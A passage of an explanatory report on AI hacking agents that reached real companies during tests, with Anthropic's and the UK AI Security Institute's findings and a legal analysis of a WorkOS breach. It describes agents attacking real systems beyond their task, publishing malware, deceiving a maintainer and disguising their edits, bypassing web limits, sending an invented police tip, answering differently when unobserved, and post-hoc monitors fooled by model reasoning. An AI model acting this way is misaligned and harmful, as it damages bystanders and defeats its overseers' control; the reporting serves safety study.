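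The organisations that the agents broke into seem not to have noticed. By 30 July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the first three, and neither had detected anything. By September it had notified everyone affected, but it did not say whether the third organisation or the one in the January case had noticed. The agents mostly used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

### What went wrong in the tests

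All seven runs took place in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company that Anthropic uses for evaluations. In each, Claude had to break into a machine belonging to a made-up company and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. Neither company noticed until the July review. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the text.

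Three of the four models left the intended target after running into trouble with it. Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the right machine without success. It searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded user records, deleted an account and continued until the company's system stopped responding. Four separate runs attacked this company.

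The test environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 systems and broke into one belonging to an unrelated company.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible, so it tried to end the run. The command to do so failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information.

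Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious program in a public repository used by Python programmers, expecting its fictional target to install it. The repository removed the program within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to check it. One of these companies leaked a credential, which the model used to get into its database. Anthropic is unsure whether the intended solution to the exercise was to publish such a program inside the simulation.

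### How the models treated signs that the systems were real

Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company's website. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the site from the test network and the name matched. When Anthropic later paused copies of the run and asked the model whether it had permission, it said yes three times out of four. When asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions weren't authorised.

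Mythos 5 noticed early on that if the internet was real, publishing its program would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. When the security companies' systems began installing the program, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The research model ran many checks and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. Much later, it recognised a real company's name, said the company was out of bounds and stopped.

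In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the framework around a model, and alignment is how far a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also saw some cause for optimism because the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. The July version had relied largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as simulated. It now thought it had been wrong to base such strong claims about the models' beliefs on what they had written.

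Researchers took each result that Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed it, alone, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described the system as real for 1% of its actions. So it was able to recognise the evidence, but something about the situation led it to interpret the same evidence as a sign that the system was not real.

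The researchers also replayed parts of the run with edited evidence. When they added signs at one point that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its route into the real repository only when told outright that the system was live, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

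Reminders of the task's limits lost much of their effect within a few steps. A reminder placed immediately before the model's next step stopped it in 90% of replays, but one placed three steps earlier stopped it in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions outweigh an instruction it has already seen. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on instructions to keep a hacking agent in bounds, because the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

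The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped later in the others, because a long run offers many chances to do so.

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their task recklessly and reasoned with bias, discounting evidence that would have required them to stop. It found no sign that they had coordinated with other agents, had goals of their own or tried to conceal their actions. In July, Axios had similarly interpreted both Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents as cases of models fixating on their assigned tests, not pursuing their own goals.

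One result slightly complicates the finding about concealment. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that no operator would read them, and in 13% otherwise. Admitting harm less often isn't the same as hiding actions, and the difference is modest, but it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who it expected to read them.

Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it used other AI models to classify most of the material. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. But the September assessment is somewhat easier to trust than the July one because it is less flattering to the company. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to its staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

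### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, while Anthropic was reviewing its own earlier tests. The institute announced the finding on 4 August, and Willison wrote "It happened again" the next day.

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the study was meant to compare a cyber range already in use with a new one. Cyber ranges are simulated networks for hacking exercises. The institute tested seven models on them, with 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately allowed internet access, to measure the most the models could do and to let the agents download tools. No agent broke out of its sandbox.

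AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, about one in five of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts it had set up, so the runs were not all independent.

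In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. Anthropic found nothing like this in its own four incidents, even though one of them involved the same model.

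In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) classed this as "genie behavior", a term he had already applied to other AI systems. It refers to a genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The term fits AISI's explanation fairly well, since the institute thinks the agent deceived people only to complete its task.

AISI also blamed its own design. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed properly trained models wouldn't need telling. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge within the limits.

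The institute discovered this through its general security monitoring, which flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. Staff shut down every run within about an hour. The runs had begun four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic's October report

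Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Test agents from four large American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had by then done this, so one developer's training methods cannot be the whole explanation.

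Claude also caused milder problems outside hacking tests. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unwanted behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Claude also sent the police an invented tip.

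Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It considered these cases much less serious than the four break-ins and described their impact as minimal. Even so, it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This was just over two weeks before the ARTEX agent first got into WorkOS's sales tool.

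In September Anthropic argued that behaviour like that in the four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. The October cases don't contradict this, because they were much milder, but they suggest that models also work around obstacles outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's own experiments support this. In simulated programming tasks that a model could not complete without testing or crossing the sandbox's boundary, Mythos 5 tried to do so in about 60% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none.

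### Faulty tests or faulty models

Some commentators see these incidents mainly as failures of test set-up. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called OpenAI's breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he found the same lessons in Anthropic's first three cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took a similar view of all four: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it."

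Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test networks had been closed as intended. Small changes to the set-up also made a large difference in its replays. A firm note from the operator prohibiting access stopped Opus 4.7 from touching the real company at all. When the research model could abandon an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of losing its target.

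But in this sentence, The Next Web assumes that the model believed what it had been told, and Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 put that in doubt. The sentence also doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which recognized that the company was real but never checked whether it had permission.

Comparing different models in the same situation helps to separate the two explanations. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious program. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. The test set-up was identical, so the difference must come from the models. However, the replays covered only one step, and the newer models were continuing a run that another model had begun. The newer models were not always better, as Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours.

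The UK study is further evidence that the models were partly at fault. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so a mistaken belief that they were offline probably does not explain what they did. The agents may still have thought the people they were deceiving were part of a game. AISI could not establish when, or to what extent, they understood that their actions were real.

Anthropic now says that leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's training was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. The exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because it suspected that the exercises made the model lazy.

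The agents reached the internet because of how the tests were set up, but the models' own conduct explains why they kept attacking strangers for hours. The set-up matters more for preventing a repeat of Anthropic's four incidents, because a closed network keeps even a reckless model off the internet. A closed network helps less when a test needs internet access, as AISI thought its own did, or when someone misconfigures the network.

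Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, published on 31 August, are meant to address both problems. Testers should run tests in a closed sandbox by default, check the sandbox before every evaluation, and confirm that each task has a solution. Anthropic also asks them to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. The instruction would still apply if the network turned out to be open, when a claim of no access would be false.

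The rules also require monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. Another new system, which uses an AI model to review records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

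## Legal responsibility for a breach nobody intended

By early December 2026, no criminal charge, lawsuit or regulator's inquiry over the WorkOS breach had become public. The researcher's country is unknown, so it isn't certain which laws apply to them. US law is the obvious place to start, because WorkOS is a US company and the main federal hacking law can apply to people abroad who break into American computers.

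### The central offence

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act also covers fraud and damage, but this offence comes closest to what WorkOS described.

Most of its elements are easy to establish here. The Act covers "protected computers", which in practice means almost anything connected to the internet. The agent obtained customer records, and WorkOS had given nobody permission to take them. A defence lawyer might argue that WorkOS had left the API open to the whole internet. But the API had a credential check, and a weak check does not amount to permission. The argument would be stronger if the records had been on a page anyone could read without signing in.

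Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* points out that the offence requires neither malice nor profit. Someone who breaks into a company out of curiosity can commit it, so WorkOS's statement that the researcher had no "malicious intent" doesn't settle whether there was a crime. The difficult questions are who accessed the tool and whether that person did so intentionally.

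### Who accessed the tool

A court can't convict an AI agent, so a prosecutor would have to show that a person or company accessed the tool through the agent. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on a similar question in a civil case. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court thought it was the customer who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's agent.

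By that reasoning, the researcher who ran the agent would be the person who accessed WorkOS's tool, not ARTEX's author or the model's developer. But Perplexity's customers had sent the agent to Amazon, whereas the researcher says they never sent theirs to WorkOS. The court also left room for a different result with more autonomous agents, or where a company's own servers communicate directly with the website. Perplexity's servers only received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent back instructions. The ruling was also preliminary, about whether Amazon was likely to win.

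According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the ruling means that a person does the accessing, and the challenge is to identify that person. If the researcher's account is true, a court might conclude that no person accessed WorkOS in the sense the Act requires.

### Whether the access was intentional

The researcher intentionally started the agent that signed in to WorkOS's tool, but that doesn't mean the researcher intentionally accessed WorkOS. Under Justice Department guidance quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), prosecutors must be able to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Someone who believed their agent was attacking invented companies in a closed test would not have known those facts.

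Lawyers disagree about how far this protects the operator of an escaped test agent. Nearly all of them were discussing large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of their arguments also apply to a lone researcher.

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. Kiran Raj, another former senior department official, took a similar view in Tucker's Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026). He argued that an agent may intend to break in, but that it would be hard to attribute that intention to a company that never asked for the break-in.

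Others think the companies face more legal risk. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's breach would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim it didn't know what its agents might do. By late October, anyone running hacking agents had good reason to know that those agents could get into real systems.

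The law firm Ballard Spahr also considers liability plausible. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by its lawyers, cites a clause about recklessness and two cases in which a program did harm that its owner had not planned. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In 2021 a court let a claim go ahead against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car.

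These precedents are of limited help in the WorkOS case. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. Only the harm was accidental, whereas the researcher says that the access itself was an accident. The recklessness clause has the same limit, because it applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then "recklessly causes damage". The clause also requires damage, which in the Act means impairing data or systems, and WorkOS reported only that the agent had copied records.

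Kajunju's argument has a similar gap, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that this one was inside WorkOS. Still, the general risk would matter more if the researcher had given the agent a vague goal and open internet access. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) treats vague instructions as a separate scenario, in which a court might consider whether unauthorised access was foreseeable. The law firm thinks intent is much harder to prove when an agent escapes its environment in a way its operator could not have anticipated.

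On the researcher's own account, a conviction for the central offence looks unlikely, but prosecutors could still bring a case. In June, President Trump told them in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. The order does not change what is illegal. In September, FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

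A lone researcher may have less protection in practice than a large company, which has lawyers and political influence. Above the Law cites the programmer Aaron Swartz, who faced 13 felony counts for bulk downloading academic articles that he was entitled to read, and who died before trial.

Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubted that such a change would help much, since laws of this kind are supposed to apply to any technology. A new criminal law could not apply to the October breach, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive punishment.

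Laws other than the CFAA could apply. If the researcher was in Britain, for example, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would also require intent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of a gap in British law, over whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system capable of this sort of harm should be an offence.

### If the researcher saw the access and let it continue

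The answer could change if the researcher noticed on, say, 27 October that the agent was inside a real company's tool and left it running. They would then have known before the bulk retrieval on 30 October that the access was unauthorised. A defence lawyer could still argue that failing to stop a program is not the same as accessing a computer. That argument would be hard to win if the researcher had restarted the agent, approved its next step or told it to collect more records. No public evidence suggests that any of this happened.

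A researcher who avoided looking could also be held responsible. US courts treat "willful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge, and Alston & Bird cites the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech*. Under that decision, a person must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Leaving an agent unattended for five days would not meet that standard by itself, but ignoring an alert that named WorkOS might.

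### The good-faith research policy

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use what they learn mainly to improve the security of the kind of system they accessed or the safety of its users. The policy doesn't cover extortion, even if the person calls it research.

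The definition does not require the owner's consent, so a researcher who looks for flaws in an unwilling company's systems might still qualify. But it fits accidental contact poorly. The researcher in the WorkOS case was apparently measuring the performance of ARTEX or its underlying models, and did not access the sales tool to find or fix a flaw in it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains that the conduct must have been good-faith research and the defendant must have intended it as such. If the researcher never meant to contact WorkOS, they had no purpose in accessing its systems.

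The researcher's lawyer could reply that the benchmark was security research, that a sandbox is a precaution against harm, and that their client came forward and handed over evidence. Prosecutors would probably give weight to all of this when deciding whether to bring a case. If the escape was accidental, the researcher's best defence is lack of intent, so they may not need the policy.

They would need the policy more if they had knowingly run the agent against real companies, but it might not protect them in that case. Copying customer records in bulk is hard to describe as avoiding harm, since a few records would have proved the flaw. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so states can still bring charges under their own computer-crime laws, and WorkOS could still sue.

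### What WorkOS could claim from the researcher

The CFAA also allows private lawsuits, and WorkOS could probably show the required $5,000 in losses from the forensics firm's bill alone. A claimant must also prove a violation of the Act, which for unauthorised access means proving that the access was intentional, although Cohen and colleagues think a private claim could rest on recklessness or foreseeability.

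Negligence does not require intent. WorkOS would have to show that the researcher owed it a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so, and thereby caused it a loss that the law compensates. WorkOS could argue that someone who runs software built to break into computers should check that the test network is closed, watch the run and be able to stop it. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the analogy of a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not intending an attack but knowing that one could happen.

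The researcher would have several defenses. If the agent broke through a well-built barrier by using an unknown flaw, the researcher may have been as careful as anyone could expect. Many US courts are also reluctant to make one stranger pay for another's financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. And WorkOS had left the tool exposed, so in most states a court could reduce any award by WorkOS's share of the blame.

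Whoever ran the ARTEX agent probably could not escape liability merely by blaming the software. Alston & Bird describes a recent California law that generally stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. WorkOS would still have to prove carelessness, unless a court considered hacking agents so dangerous that their operators must pay for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. This rule, called strict liability, traditionally applies to people who keep wild animals such as tigers, but no court is known to have applied it to an AI agent.

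Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel* suggests other possible claims: breach of contract, where an agent violates a platform's terms, and violation of state computer-trespass laws. The researcher may have had no contract with WorkOS, though they could have broken the terms of whichever company supplied the model or rented them the computers. WorkOS could also try to sue others, such as the researcher's employer if there was one.

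WorkOS seems unlikely to sue, since it publicly thanked the researcher. Hugging Face had much more evidence and a much richer possible defendant in OpenAI, but chose not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### What customers could claim from WorkOS

Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that the breached company can be a defendant too. WorkOS's customers have an easier argument about carelessness than WorkOS does, because the company has admitted that the tool's protections had gaps and that closing them would have lessened or prevented the breach. US courts generally don't let claimants prove negligence from repairs made afterwards, but these admissions concern the tool before the repairs.

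WorkOS could reply that no company prevents every mistake, that it kept its production services separate, and that it responded quickly once it noticed. It has a better defence on harm, because claimants in federal court must show a concrete injury, and a business email address that ended up with a researcher who then deleted it is a weak example of one. A customer that could trace a fraudulent payment to the stolen records would have a much stronger case. Business customers would also have to check their contracts, which often limit what a software supplier has to pay.

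People still file lawsuits when their cases are weak. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) reported that a California man brought a class action against OpenAI and its supplier Mixpanel in December 2025. The exposed data included names, email addresses, locations and technical details about users. He claimed that the companies had broken a duty to protect it and an implied contract with their users.

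### Whom WorkOS had to notify

Every US state has a law that requires companies to notify people of certain data breaches. Most of these laws apply when an intruder gets a person's name together with something more sensitive, such as a Social Security number or bank details. Many also cover an email address together with its password. They usually wouldn't cover the business contact details that WorkOS listed. Whether they cover the support messages is less certain, because customers may have pasted almost anything into them, and WorkOS would have had to read the messages to find out. WorkOS's contracts may also have required it to tell customers about breaches that these laws don't cover.

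EU law is much broader. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a named employee's work email address is personal data. A company that decides how to use such data must notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The regulation can apply to US companies that sell in Europe, but WorkOS has not said whether any of the copied records concerned people there.

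If the rule did apply, the 72 hours probably began when WorkOS noticed the access on 30 October, rather than when the access began on 25 October. They would have run out on 2 November, the day of the first bulletin. A public bulletin does not count as notice to a regulator, and WorkOS mentioned no regulator in it. WorkOS also could not have relied on the researcher's assurances to decide that the risk was low, because the researcher contacted it only after the bulletin appeared.

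The end-user email addresses may fall under a different part of the regulation. If WorkOS held them only on behalf of its customers, it had to tell those customers without undue delay, and each customer then had to decide whether to notify a regulator. In the earlier example, the calendar company would have to consider whether the bank's employee was at risk, although neither had any part in the breach.

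The researcher may not have had to report the escape to anyone. California, New York and Illinois each have a transparency law for AI developers, but according to *Media Monitor*, the duty to report covers only "critical safety incidents". These include events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and some cases in which a model's deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The WorkOS breach fell far below the harm thresholds, and a researcher using somebody else's framework and model would probably not count as a developer under those laws.
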